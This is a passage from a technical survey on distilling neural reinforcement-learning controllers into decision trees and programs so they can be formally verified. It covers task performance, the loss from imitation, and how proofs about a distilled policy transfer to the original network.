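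The comparison also favours the formula networks. For each task, Putrich and colleagues trained them with 12 combinations of settings and chose one for the timing results, giving priority to those that the verifier proved safe. They did not select the teacher by verification result. To measure task performance, they instead chose the networks that reached the goal most often. The classification networks usually matched their teachers' rate of reaching the goal, but the best regression networks fell short by 50 percentage points or more on six tasks, so a network that is easy to verify does not always do the task well.

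### Verifying the network directly

Researchers originally distilled networks because verifiers could not handle them, but this is now less often true. *Verification of AI-controlled systems* (Schilling, 2023) compares three neural verifiers on a simulated car whose controller has 500 hidden units. Sherlock took 526 seconds, and JuliaReach took 93. A method based on *polynomial zonotopes*, which can describe sets with curved boundaries, took 3 seconds. The quadcopter comparison with a 2019 verifier therefore probably overstates the current advantage of trees.

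Neural networks usually give similar actions in similar states, which helps set-based methods because a set of states tends to stay together. A tree can give opposite actions on the two sides of a test, which splits the set. However, a network can output infinitely many different actions, so the verifier has to bound a range of actions for each set.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, can analyse the whole closed loop. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), Li, Zhong and colleagues explain how to combine the controller, the dynamics and a Lyapunov function V in one calculation. The verifier computes a linear lower bound on how far V falls in one step from the states in a box, and splits the box if this bound fails to prove a decrease. It allows a small tolerance near the goal and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

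The same procedure can check barrier functions, like those used for shields, or bound the states that the system can reach. Unlike sum-of-squares methods, it does not require polynomial dynamics, and the dynamics can be a neural network. But someone has to supply the Lyapunov or barrier function, or train it together with the controller. The verifier may also return "unknown".

None of the studies described here compares α,β-CROWN on a neural teacher with a tree verifier on the distilled tree for the same closed-loop property. Jain and colleagues made the closest comparison, using the same tasks, abstraction method and type of computer for both, but their neural solver was Marabou and most of their tasks had integer states. Chang and colleagues' test of exact conversion did not use a specialised neural verifier.

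The evidence for trees is strongest in planning tasks with integer variables and a few discrete actions. In these tasks, the verifier can analyze large sets of states exactly, and tree ensembles often match the neural policies they imitate. For a smooth controller with continuous outputs, it makes sense to try verifying the network directly first, since this avoids any loss from imitation and the proof applies to the network itself.

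Trees are also easy to repair, as in toy Pong, but some networks now are too. Kresse and colleagues use networks that round the state to a finite set of cells and choose one action for each cell. Gradient descent can train these networks directly, and each one is exactly equivalent to a logic circuit. When verification fails, their method searches backwards for a step where a different action would have kept the system safe, and changes the action only in the relevant cells. On three continuous control tasks, including adaptive cruise control, it repaired controllers that had failed verification, without distilling them into trees.

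## Where distillation fails on complex control tasks (2018 to 2026)

A safety proof is of little use if the distilled policy cannot do its task. Trees and programs usually match their teachers on simple benchmarks, but they often fall short on walking robots and in games with many objects, for several reasons that call for different remedies. Other trees match the teacher's return but are too large for a closed-loop proof to be practical.

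### Results across many tasks

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports the returns of trees with up to 1,024 leaves on ten standard tasks. The state and action sizes in this table come from the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, which used the same tasks.

| Task | State variables | Action | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 3 choices | −101 | −102 |
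| Continuous mountain car | 2 | 1 number | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 number | −174 | −207 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 choices | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 choices | −84 | −86 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 4 choices | 149 | 233 |
| Continuous lunar lander | 8 | 2 numbers | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 numbers | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 numbers | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 numbers | 3,917 | 1,815 |

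Eight of the trees came fairly close to their teachers' returns or exceeded them. The half-cheetah tree kept only 56% of its teacher's return, and the tree for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, kept 46%. The paper suggests that 1,024 leaves were too few. That is plausible, but these two tasks have both the most state variables and the most outputs, so the table cannot show whether the number of state variables or the number of outputs causes the loss.

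Kohler and colleagues compared 15 types of small policy (linear policies, axis-aligned and oblique trees with up to 128 nodes, and very small ReLU networks) on 16 tasks. No type was best on every task, but networks tended to do best on classic control and trees on Atari games. No policy solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables and 18 actions. The small networks failed there too, so tree structure cannot fully explain the failure.

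They also fitted a statistical model to predict how much computation the best small policies need per action. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance, though 16 tasks are few for such an estimate. Their definition of "solved" is lenient for some tasks. The half-cheetah threshold was 3,000, about a third of the network's return in the table above.

### Slanted boundaries

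An axis-aligned tree needs a staircase of splits to follow a slanted boundary, and that staircase can become very large. Suppose every state variable runs from 0 to 1, and the teacher switches actions where the sum of all the variables crosses a fixed value. An oblique tree can copy this rule with one test.

At a resolution of 0.1, the staircase splits the range of every variable except the last into ten intervals. With d variables, this divides the state space into 10^(d−1) columns, and the tree needs one threshold on the last variable in each column. The number of leaves is therefore on the order of 10 in two dimensions, 1,000 in four and a billion in ten.

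This estimate assumes that the boundary depends on all the variables; one that slants in only two of ten needs about ten columns. It also assumes that the tree follows the whole boundary, including parts that the system never visits. It counts the cells of a regular grid, and a tree with unequal boxes may need fewer. The figures therefore show how quickly the problem grows with the number of variables, not how large a particular tree will be. For the half-cheetah's 17 variables, the estimate is 10¹⁶, but a tree with about 5,000 leaves has imitated a running policy well.

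Results on Atari games are direct evidence that slanted boundaries matter. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues introduced INTERPRETER, which distils a network into an oblique tree and prints it as a short Python program. Each test in the program compares either one variable or the difference between two variables with a threshold. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their teacher networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees limited to axis-aligned (single-variable) tests did not come close to their teachers on any of the games, even with many nodes.

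This seems to contradict VIPER's result on Pong, where an axis-aligned tree with 769 nodes played perfectly. The inputs probably explain the difference. INTERPRETER's trees used the positions of objects, while VIPER's tree also used the ball's velocity. Velocity is the difference between two successive positions. Each split in an axis-aligned tree tests only one variable, so the tree can test velocity directly only if velocity is an input. The same game can therefore be hard or easy for an axis-aligned tree, depending on which variables it is given.

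A program can also match its teacher without solving the game. The 2024 INTERPRETER study scored each program relative to its own teacher on eight games, including Seaquest. The 2025 study required 2,000 points to solve Seaquest, and no policy did.

### Continuous actions and the half-cheetah

The half-cheetah has six joints, and its policy outputs a torque for each. Bastani and colleagues distilled a neural network policy for it into a decision tree with 9,757 nodes. The tree's return was 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189.

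A tree of that size has 4,879 leaves, so if each leaf holds one fixed set of torques, the tree can produce at most that many different sets. Even a coarse grid with five levels per joint has 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so the tree can succeed only if running requires fewer than a third of them.

An analysis of another half-cheetah network supports this explanation. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) recorded 5,000 states from five runs and grouped similar ones. They tried between 2 and 20 groups and chose ten, the number that made the next group easiest to predict from the current one. The robot passed through these groups in a nearly repeating order. A tree that imitates such a gait has to be accurate only near this cycle.

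This concentration helps the return but not a closed-loop proof, which has to cover every state that a disturbance or a different start could produce, including states far from the usual gait, where the tree had little training data. Bastani and colleagues reported no proof about the half-cheetah tree. A property of the controller alone, such as a torque limit, would still be easy to verify, because a program can check the 4,879 leaves one by one. But two steps allow up to 23.8 million sequences of leaves, and a closed-loop verifier would also need a model of how the robot's body moves and hits the ground.

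Loss of return and loss of verifiability are thus separate failures. The 1,024-leaf half-cheetah tree is about a fifth the size of VIPER's tree, so a verifier has fewer cases to check, but it lost 44% of its teacher's return. Its return was still higher than that of VIPER's tree, 5,023 compared with 4,014, because its teacher was more than twice as good as VIPER's. The share of return that a tree keeps depends partly on how hard its teacher is to copy, so percentages from studies with different teachers are not directly comparable.

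Kohler and colleagues report that INTERPRETER's programs matched the network on the half-cheetah with at most 64 nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* took its distillation method from that study, yet its much larger tree fell far short. The pruning paper describes fitting the tree once to pairs that the teacher generated, without DAgger's repeated rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

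INTERPRETER failed on Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. These robots can fall, which ends the run and forfeits all later reward, while the half-cheetah keeps running until time is up. VIPER's weights were designed for such critical states, but calculating them requires finding the worst action in each state, which existing versions can do only for a finite list of actions. For continuous actions, Kohler and colleagues used plain DAgger in both studies. A harmless torque error then counts as much in training as an equally large one that topples the robot. This may be why robots that can fall are harder, although neither study tested it.

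Fixed actions in the leaves can also make a controller behave worse without affecting its score. In the tilting pole example from the start of this history, a tilt of θ and a correction of u give a next tilt of 1.2θ + u. The three-leaf tree applies no correction up to 1 degree, so a tilt of 1 grows to 1.2, drops to 0.44 after a correction of −1, then climbs back above 1, and this cycle repeats forever. The two-unit network applies −θ in this range, which reduces the tilt from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.04. Both controllers keep the pole up in every run, so their scores are the same.

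*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a distilled tree for this kind of behaviour, considering the coarseness of its actions, rapid switching between them (chattering) and endless cycles around the target. The tree kept its teacher's 100% success rate. The paper concludes that the tree is bounded-input bounded-output stable, meaning that bounded inputs cannot make the outputs grow without limit. This is weaker than the convergence that Bastani and colleagues proved for their cart-pole tree, because a system can be stable in this sense and still cycle forever.

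### Symbols instead of pixels

VIPER's Pong tree took as input numbers that a separate procedure had extracted from the image, not the raw pixels. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems and note that most proofs need a model of the dynamics in terms of such variables. Writing equations of motion for raw pixels seems infeasible.

But a proof about such a tree assumes the numbers are right and leaves out whatever produces them. One way to include that part is to assume a limit on its error. In the tilting pole example, suppose the sensor may be wrong by up to 2.3 degrees. The tree might then apply no correction at a true tilt of 3.3, and the next tilt would be 3.96, still within the safe interval of −4 to 4. The other leaves are also safe, so the proof still holds. If the error can reach 2.5 degrees, a true tilt of 3.5 can read as 1. The tree then applies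 no correction, the tilt becomes 4.2, and the pole has fallen.

The robustness proofs for Pong give a similar margin at the five states that Bastani and colleagues tested, where errors below 0.5 in every input could not change the action. The proofs cover only small errors, so they do not apply when a detector misses the ball entirely or confuses it with another object.

INTERPRETER's inputs are even further removed from vision, because they come from OCAtari, a tool that reads the positions of game objects from the console's memory. This is a sensible way to study trees without building an object detector, but a robot or car has no memory that already holds the positions of the objects around it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* suggests that a driving system could use a network for perception and a distilled tree as a safety layer for planning.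 A proof about that tree would not cover cases where the network failed to detect a pedestrian.

Lists of objects can also omit essential information. In Seaquest, the submarine has limited oxygen, and Kohler and colleagues note that a policy cannot react to the oxygen level if the symbols do not include it. In Ms. Pac-Man, an object detector may treat the maze walls as background. Such omissions also affect verification, because nobody can state the requirement "the submarine never runs out of oxygen" in a model without an oxygen variable.

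Readable symbols make some faults easy to find. One INTERPRETER program for Pong tested the opponent's vertical position, which was 99.9% correlated with the ball's in training. When Kohler and colleagues replaced that variable with the ball's position, the program also coped with an opponent that stands still after hitting the ball. Seaquest gives no reward for saving individual divers, and the original program saved at least one in only 18.6% of runs. Adding one rule, to go up after collecting a diver, raised this to 98.5%. The edited programs no longer imitate their teachers, so proofs about these programs don't apply to the teachers.

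### Policies that depend on the past

A tree that reads only the current state cannot copy a policy that uses memory. Suppose a robot passes a sign that points left or right, drives along a corridor, and then turns at a junction. At the junction, its sensors give the same readings whichever way the sign pointed. A network with memory can turn correctly every time, but a memoryless tree has to make the same turn in both cases, so it goes the wrong way in half of the runs.

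The tree still has 95% fidelity, because it agrees with the teacher on the first nine decisions and on the tenth half the time. Neither more training data nor a larger tree would help, since the data contain the same input with two different labels.

Supplying the missing information as an input fixes this. If a variable records which way the sign pointed, one extra test solves the task. VIPER's Pong tree already receives some history through the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), since computing jerk takes four successive positions. The racing programs of Verma and colleagues also used history, adding up the last five sensor readings. Five readings would still be too few for the robot at the junction, which saw the sign before then.

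A controller with memory makes a closed-loop proof larger because the remembered values become part of the state. If the controller uses the last five readings of four sensors, the verifier must track 20 variables instead of four. Each yes-or-no value that the controller remembers can double the number of cases.

### Trees that have to cooperate

In a team, each agent's best action depends on what the others do. The simplest approach, which *MAVIPER* calls IVIPER, is to run VIPER separately for each agent while the others follow their original networks. Each tree learns to work with skilled partners, but after deployment its partners are other trees, which make mistakes it never encountered in training.

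Which states the trees get wrong matters as much as how many they get wrong. Suppose two trees each choose the right action in 90% of states, and the team succeeds only where both are right. The team then succeeds in 90% of states if the trees fail in the same ones, but in only 80% if they never fail in the same state.

MAVIPER changes VIPER in three places:

1. All the trees act together when collecting new data, so each one sees the states that the whole team reaches.
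2. The weight of a state for one agent is the difference between its teacher's action and its worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do.
3. The trees grow together, one level at a time. Before each split, the algorithm predicts what the finished trees would do and removes states where too few of them would act correctly. The agents therefore do not spend splits on states where the team would fail anyway.

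The experiments used small simulated worlds and teachers trained with MADDPG, a version of DDPG for several agents. In one world, two defenders must cover two targets at once while an adversary that is not told which target is real tries to reach the real one. In another, two predators chase two faster prey. The table shows results for trees of depth 4, averaged over five kinds of opponent.

| Policy | Defenders' success | Adversary's success | Predators' catches per run | Times prey were caught per run |
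|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 0.89 | 0.69 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| MAVIPER | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| IVIPER | 0.33 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Plain imitation | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The defenders' results are the clearest evidence that coordination was the problem. A single IVIPER defender did reasonably well alongside a neural partner, but two IVIPER defenders together succeeded only a third of the time. The trees' most important variables suggest why. Both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target, while the MAVIPER defenders usually relied on different targets from each other. All three methods also left the adversary performing far worse than its network, but coordination cannot explain that loss because the adversary acts alone. *MAVIPER* suggests that the adversary needs a more complex policy than these trees can represent.

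MAVIPER's advantage also depends on how the defenders are scored. At depth 6, it did no better than IVIPER or plain imitation when scored by reward instead of success. Reward depends partly on how well the adversary plays, so success at covering the targets is probably the better test of coordination.

Growing the trees together takes a lot of computation. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* presents HYDRAVIPER, which instead coordinates the agents through the choice of training data. It averages the teachers' Q-values over the team and weights each state by the loss from the team's worst joint action. It then grows each agent's tree separately on the same weighted data. It also allocates more of its simulation budget to later rounds, when the trees behave more like the final ones. In coordination tasks and traffic-signal control, it matched the best existing methods in a fraction of the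 running time.

Finding the worst joint action takes much more computation in large teams. Seven traffic lights with four settings each have 4⁷ = 16,384 joint actions, so HYDRAVIPER can divide the agents into smaller groups that influence each other. The number of cases also multiplies in verification, because a proof about the team has to consider the trees together. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,801 leaves each at depth 15, so two trees have about 3.2 million pairs of leaves, although many pairs may be impossible.

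### Remedies and their cost to a proof

Giving the tree better input variables is often the easiest remedy. Velocities and differences between positions are linear in the recorded positions, so a tree that tests them still divides the state space into polyhedra. Other useful variables are not linear. In the multi-agent trees just described, 18% of the tests use the distance to the nearest target. If this is the straight-line distance, the leaves have curved boundaries in terms of the agents' positions, and a solver for linear inequalities cannot handle them without an approximation.

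Oblique tests shrink the tree but make each leaf harder to analyse. A verifier that tracks boxes can no longer split them exactly, and computing a robustness radius requires linear programs. INTERPRETER's tests are easier to analyse than most oblique tests, because checking whether a set of inequalities between pairs of variables has a solution is a shortest-path problem, which fast algorithms can solve. Their main drawback is the memory they need during training. Seaquest has 172 variables in this study, which give 14,706 differences, so ten rounds of 10,000 states produce about 1.5 billion numbers. Training ran out of memory on such games until Kohler and colleagues removed variables that never changed, which left 54 variables and 1,431 differences. A proof about the resulting tree has to assume that the removed variables also stay constant when the tree is deployed.

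Decision trees with linear formulas in their leaves suit continuous actions. In Orfanos and Lelis's comparison, they earned nearly twice VIPER's return on the half-cheetah and about six times its return on Walker2d. If the dynamics are linear, the closed loop remains linear within each leaf. Otherwise, the verifier has to handle an action that varies across the leaf instead of a constant one.

Yasui and colleagues' analysis suggests a richer kind of leaf, in which each torque is a sum of curves, one for each state variable. They approximated the network's torques this way in each of their ten phases. The range of such a sum over a box is easy to compute, because the ranges of the individual curves can be added. But they used the sums only to explain the network, and they found the phases with a nonlinear projection of the states, so a controller built this way would need a simpler rule for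 deciding which phase it is in.

A policy can also use several trees, and its complexity depends on how they are combined. In the Atari game Tennis, no single INTERPRETER tree matched the network. Kohler and colleagues trained one 32-node tree for playing above the net and another for playing below it, with a test on the players' positions to choose between them. The pair beat single trees of 32 and 64 nodes. The numbers of leaves add when only one tree acts at a time, as here, but multiply when a mixture combines the outputs of all its trees, as in the ensembles in the previous section. *MAVIPER* judges that the mixtures in *MoËT* improve on VIPER too little to justify their extra complexity.

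Pruning gives up some return for a smaller proof. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* removes the least visited branches and undoes any cut that lowers the return too far. For the continuous lunar lander, this reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 and the return from 236.5 to 206.4. The return of 206.4 may be partly luck, since the trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored about 168 and 194, and returns varied widely from run to run. Visit counts are also a questionable guide to safety, because a branch that handles a rare emergency is seldom visited. If the test runs contain no such emergency, the average return will not show the effect of removing that branch.

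## What a proof about the distilled policy says about the network (2019 to 2026)

A safety proof for a distilled policy does not apply to the network it imitates unless a bound limits how far the two can differ. Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a shield because the network may behave in ways that the simpler program does not capture. The shield avoids this problem by checking the network's actions as it runs. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) trains a distilled policy to behave like the original, but its formal guarantees also apply only to the distilled policy.

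*Guarantee transfer* is an argument that carries a proved property over to the network. It can rest on four kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence about the two policies | Consequence for the network |
|---|---|
| A proof that their actions are equal in every state | It has every property of the distilled policy |
| A proof that their actions differ by at most ε in every state | It is safe if the safety proof leaves room for an error of ε |
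| A limit on their difference, estimated from random runs | A new random run is safe with at least a stated probability |
| Measured agreement on a sample of states | Usually no useful guarantee |

Exact conversion provides the first kind for small ReLU networks.

### A limit that holds in every state

Take a system with one state variable x, whose next state is 1.1x + u. The distilled policy is u = −0.6x, which halves x at every step. Suppose a solver has proved that the network's action is always within 0.05 of −0.6x. The difference acts as a disturbance e between −0.05 and 0.05, so the next state under the network is 0.5x + e.

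Now start both systems in the same state, and let d be the gap between them. The next gap is 0.5d + e. It is at most 0.05 after one step, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three. It never exceeds

0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.1

If the distilled policy keeps x between −1 and 1, the network therefore keeps it between −1.1 and 1.1. The limit of 0.05 must hold over this entire wider range, because the network may reach states that the distilled policy never does.

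The gap stays small because the distilled policy halves it at every step. With the weaker policy u = −0.05x, the next state would be 1.05x, and the same error of 0.05 could produce a gap of 0.63 after ten steps and 10.5 after 50.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, apply the argument in the opposite direction. Their teacher is a model predictive controller with a safety proof, and the student is a network that takes less computation to run. They design the controller to tolerate an error of up to ε in its own actions, then train the network to stay within ε. When the controller plans ahead, it keeps the state n steps away at a distance from every limit of at least

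(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) · L_u · ε

Here L limits how much the next state can change per unit of change in the current state, and L_u limits how much it can change per unit of change in the action. In the example above, L is 1.1 and L_u is 1, so the margin is 0.8 after 10 steps and 2.9 after 20. These margins are much larger than 0.1 because the formula holds the planned actions fixed and so omits the feedback that shrinks the gap. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can grow with the length of the plan and, in extreme cases, leave the controller without a feasible plan.

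Samples alone cannot prove that an error stays below ε everywhere, so Alsmeier and colleagues combine them with *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how quickly a function's output can change. In the simplest version of the argument, the teacher and student have constants L₁ and L₂ and agree to within η at every training state, and every other state lies within a distance r of a training state. The two then differ by at most η + (L₁ + L₂)r. With both constants at 0.6, η at 0.002 and r at 0.04, this limit is 0.05. Covering the range from −1 to 1 this densely takes 25 training states for one state variable and 25⁴, or 390,625, for four.

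### Why a tree needs a different calculation

The gap calculation relied on the fact that −0.6x gives similar actions in similar states. *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) proves a continuous-time version for two controllers that differ by at most μ. It requires

K_u · μ · τ · e^((K_x + K_u·K)τ) < δ

where δ is the safety margin, τ is the length of time, K_x and K_u limit how strongly the system responds to its state and to the action, and K is the second controller's Lipschitz constant. If all three constants are 1, μ must be less than about a seventh of δ for τ = 1, and less than a thousandth for τ = 3. The lemma also assumes that the first controller has a Lipschitz constant. A tree with a fixed action in each leaf has none, because its action jumps at each threshold.

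Suppose the network in the one-variable system is u = −0.4x, and a tree with three leaves imitates it. The tree's action is −0.4 if x is above 0.5, +0.4 if x is below −0.5, and 0 otherwise. It differs from the network's action by at most 0.2 for every x between −1 and 1. Under the tree, a state of 0.50 leads to 0.55, but a state of 0.51 leads to 0.161. Two runs that were 0.01 apart are 0.389 apart one step later, so the earlier calculation no longer limits the gap.

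Instead of comparing runs, a verifier can follow a set of states through the tree, as Schilling and colleagues did, and let the action in each leaf vary by 0.2 in either direction:

| Leaf | Tree's action | Possible network actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 < x ≤ 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 | above −0.05, at most 0.9 |
| −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | between −0.75 and 0.75 |
| −1 ≤ x < −0.5 | +0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | at least −0.9, below 0.05 |

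Every next state lies between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves this interval under the network's control, even though its trajectory may be quite different from the one the tree produces.

Another argument uses the network's smoothness instead of the tree's. The network multiplies any gap by 0.7, so the gap between its run and the tree's never exceeds 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. But the tree's runs can keep returning to states near 0.55, so this guarantees only that the network stays within about 1.22. It also requires a proven Lipschitz constant for the network, or something similar, whereas the table requires only the error limit.

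That error limit must be at least half the size of the tree's jump at a threshold, because a ReLU network with a continuous output cannot jump. In the example, the jump is 0.4, so the error of 0.2 is the lowest possible. If a tree has only a few coarse actions, the verifier must therefore allow a large disturbance. Making the jumps smaller requires more leaves or a linear formula in each leaf. If the network chooses from a discrete set of actions, the verifier must allow every action the network might take wherever it cannot prove that the network agrees with the tree.

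Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, used this set-based approach to verify a network through a smaller network. Their method has three steps:

1. Join the two networks into one that runs both on the same input and subtracts their outputs. If one network has fewer layers, add layers that pass its values on unchanged.
2. Use a neural network verifier to find the largest possible output of the joined network. This is ρ, the worst-case difference between the two controllers.
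3. Compute the closed-loop reachable states with the small network, widening its set of possible actions by a margin based on ρ at every step.

The verifier still has to analyse the large network in the second step, but only once rather than at every time step. The same idea would work for a tree, with one query for each leaf.

Xiang and Shao tested the method on a car that must keep its distance when the car in front brakes. The original controller had five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the replacement had two layers of five. The worst-case difference was 1.0234, about half the size of the front car's braking command. Computing the reachable states over 300 control periods took 12.355 seconds with the original network and 1.099 seconds with the small one. Xiang and Shao do not report how long it took to compute ρ.

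However, the published algorithm widens the actions by only ρ/2, which is not enough. If the original network always outputs 1 and the small one always outputs 0, then ρ is 1, but a margin of 0.5 around 0 does not include 1. The idea is sound with a margin of ρ, but the cruise-control result would have to be recomputed with that margin to count as a proof.

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) compares whole closed loops instead of single actions. It analyses how far a system under a neural controller can deviate from a reference system with a controller that engineers have already proved safe by classical methods.

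### Statistical limits for image-based controllers

When the teacher reads camera images, researchers usually cannot prove a result for every input, so they use random runs to estimate how much the teacher and the distilled policy differ. Alsmeier and colleagues describe an early method that trained a network to imitate a predictive controller and tested the network's error with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent runs, the inequality gives a probability of at most exp(−2nt²) that the true failure rate exceeds the measured rate by more than t. About 23,000 runs without a failure therefore give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

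Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, combined random runs with a closed-loop proof. Their teachers were convolutional networks that took a camera-style image and a velocity as input. The students were networks with two layers of 20 neurons that took the system's physical state instead, such as a position and a speed. The method works as follows:

1. Train one or more students on the teacher's runs, with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants to make the students easier to verify.
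2. Compute a set that contains every state the student can reach at each step.
3. Divide the starting states into regions. In each region, run the teacher and the student from 60 random starting states, and record the greatest distance between them at any step of each pair of runs.
4. Sort the 60 distances, take the 58th smallest, and widen the student's reachable sets by that amount.
5. Declare the starting states safe if the widened set at the final step lies inside the goal region.

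In another version, Geng and colleagues record the largest difference between the two controllers' actions and treat it as a disturbance in the reachability calculation, as in the tree example. None of the students were trees, but step 3 would also work for a tree because it only compares runs.

The choice of the 58th distance comes from *conformal prediction*. If a new starting state is drawn the same way as the 60 earlier ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 61 ranks. It exceeds the 58th smallest of the earlier distances only if it ranks 59th, 60th or 61st, which has a probability of 3/61, or 4.9%. This holds for any distribution of distances. With fewer than 19 runs, even the largest distance would not be enough for 95% confidence.

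*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the assumption behind this argument, which is that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If the lighting changes after the 60 runs, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Geng and colleagues also assume that each state always produces the same image.

Their theorem states that, with a probability of at least 95%, the widened set contains the teacher's runs from every starting state in the region, but the argument supports this only for one new random starting state. If 1% of the starting states lead to runs far outside the widened set, a new random run still stays inside 99% of the time, but the set does not contain all of the teacher's runs. The 60 test runs would miss this 1% completely more than half the time.

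The same problem arises when Geng and colleagues combine regions. The pendulum task has 64 regions, and if the limit for each held independently with a probability of exactly 95%, the chance of all 64 holding would be about 4%. A weaker claim still holds despite both objections. For a random starting state, the teacher's run has at most a 5% chance of leaving the widened set for its region, averaged over the random choice of test runs.

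The experiments checked whether the system was in its goal region at a fixed final step. Geng and colleagues estimated which starting states were safe by dividing them into small cells and calling a cell safe if ten simulated runs from it all succeeded. The table shows the share of safe cells that each method identified. The first method applied conformal prediction to the teacher's runs, with no student and no reachability calculation. The other two used several students.

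| Task | Final step | Teacher's runs alone | Widened by distance | Widened by action difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30 | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 60 | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 20 | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

At least 97.9% of the cells that each method declared safe were safe in the simulations. On every task, the distance-based version recognised more safe cells than testing the teacher alone, so the student's reachability calculation added useful information. The action-based version recognised fewer than testing the teacher alone on two of the three tasks, because it adds the error allowance again at every step, which keeps enlarging the reachable set. With a single student, it recognised only 6% of the safe pendulum cells.

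Random errors in the state the simulator used to draw the image reduced the share of recognised cells but hardly affected the accuracy of the "safe" verdicts. For the pendulum, the distance-based share fell from 79.4% to 52.7% at the higher reported noise level.

Another option is to leave the controller unchanged and apply the statistical bound to perception. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which one network estimates the state from images or laser scans and a separate controller acts on the estimate. It bounds the estimation error by conformal prediction and passes the bounded error to a reachability tool as noise.

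A simple way to cover a whole run is to bound the error at each step separately and add up the failure probabilities. For 95% confidence over 60 steps, each step's failure probability can be at most 0.05/60, which requires at least 1,199 calibration runs and gives loose error limits. The 2025 study instead divides the state space into regions with different error limits, because errors can depend on the state. For example, a camera image may blur only at high speed. On a mountain car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this method gave much smaller reachable sets than one whose limits vary with time. The confidence again applies to random starting states and noise, not to every possible run.

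### Measured agreement in a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal, relies on measured agreement between trees and networks. In its main experiment, five simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have up to 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays still or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to drones within a distance of 8. Farooq and Iqbal distilled each drone's neural policy into a tree of depth 15.

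Fidelity depended heavily on the trees' inputs. With the 14 numbers that each drone observes, the trees matched the networks in 78.2% of held-out decisions. Adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 89.4%. Adding message features then raised it to 94.7%, and adding task features, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%. Fidelity also depended on the type of message. Trees for two other kinds of policy, whose messages were continuous vectors, reached only 86.3% and 84.7%, although those teams did the task about equally well.

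Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into models for PRISM, a *probabilistic model checker*, which computes the probability that a random process with finitely many states ever meets a given condition. The randomness came from the drones' starting positions and from the leaves, where the model takes the tree's action with probability 0.94 on average and a random alternative otherwise. The model therefore only approximates even the trees. When Farooq and Iqbal made the leaves deterministic, the estimated collision probability fell from 0.3% to 0.25%.

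A joint model of five drones would have too many states, so the analysis covered two at a time and represented the others by random behaviour estimated from 1,000 separate runs. Five drones form ten pairs, and the probability of any collision is at most the sum of the ten pairwise probabilities. For three drones, a joint model was still feasible and gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairwise sum. The full analysis took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

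The model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%, and did not divide the roles between drones clearly enough (68.8%, with 75% required).

To find out whether these results carried over, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the 18 properties:

| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks | Difference | 95% margin |
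|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

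Farooq and Iqbal write that the safety differences all lie within their 95% confidence intervals, but in the table every difference is larger than its margin. The margins match the sampling error of 10,000 episodes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the six gaps. The gaps are small, though, and the networks did better than the tree model in every row. The comparison leaves out two of the five safety properties, deadlock and staying connected.

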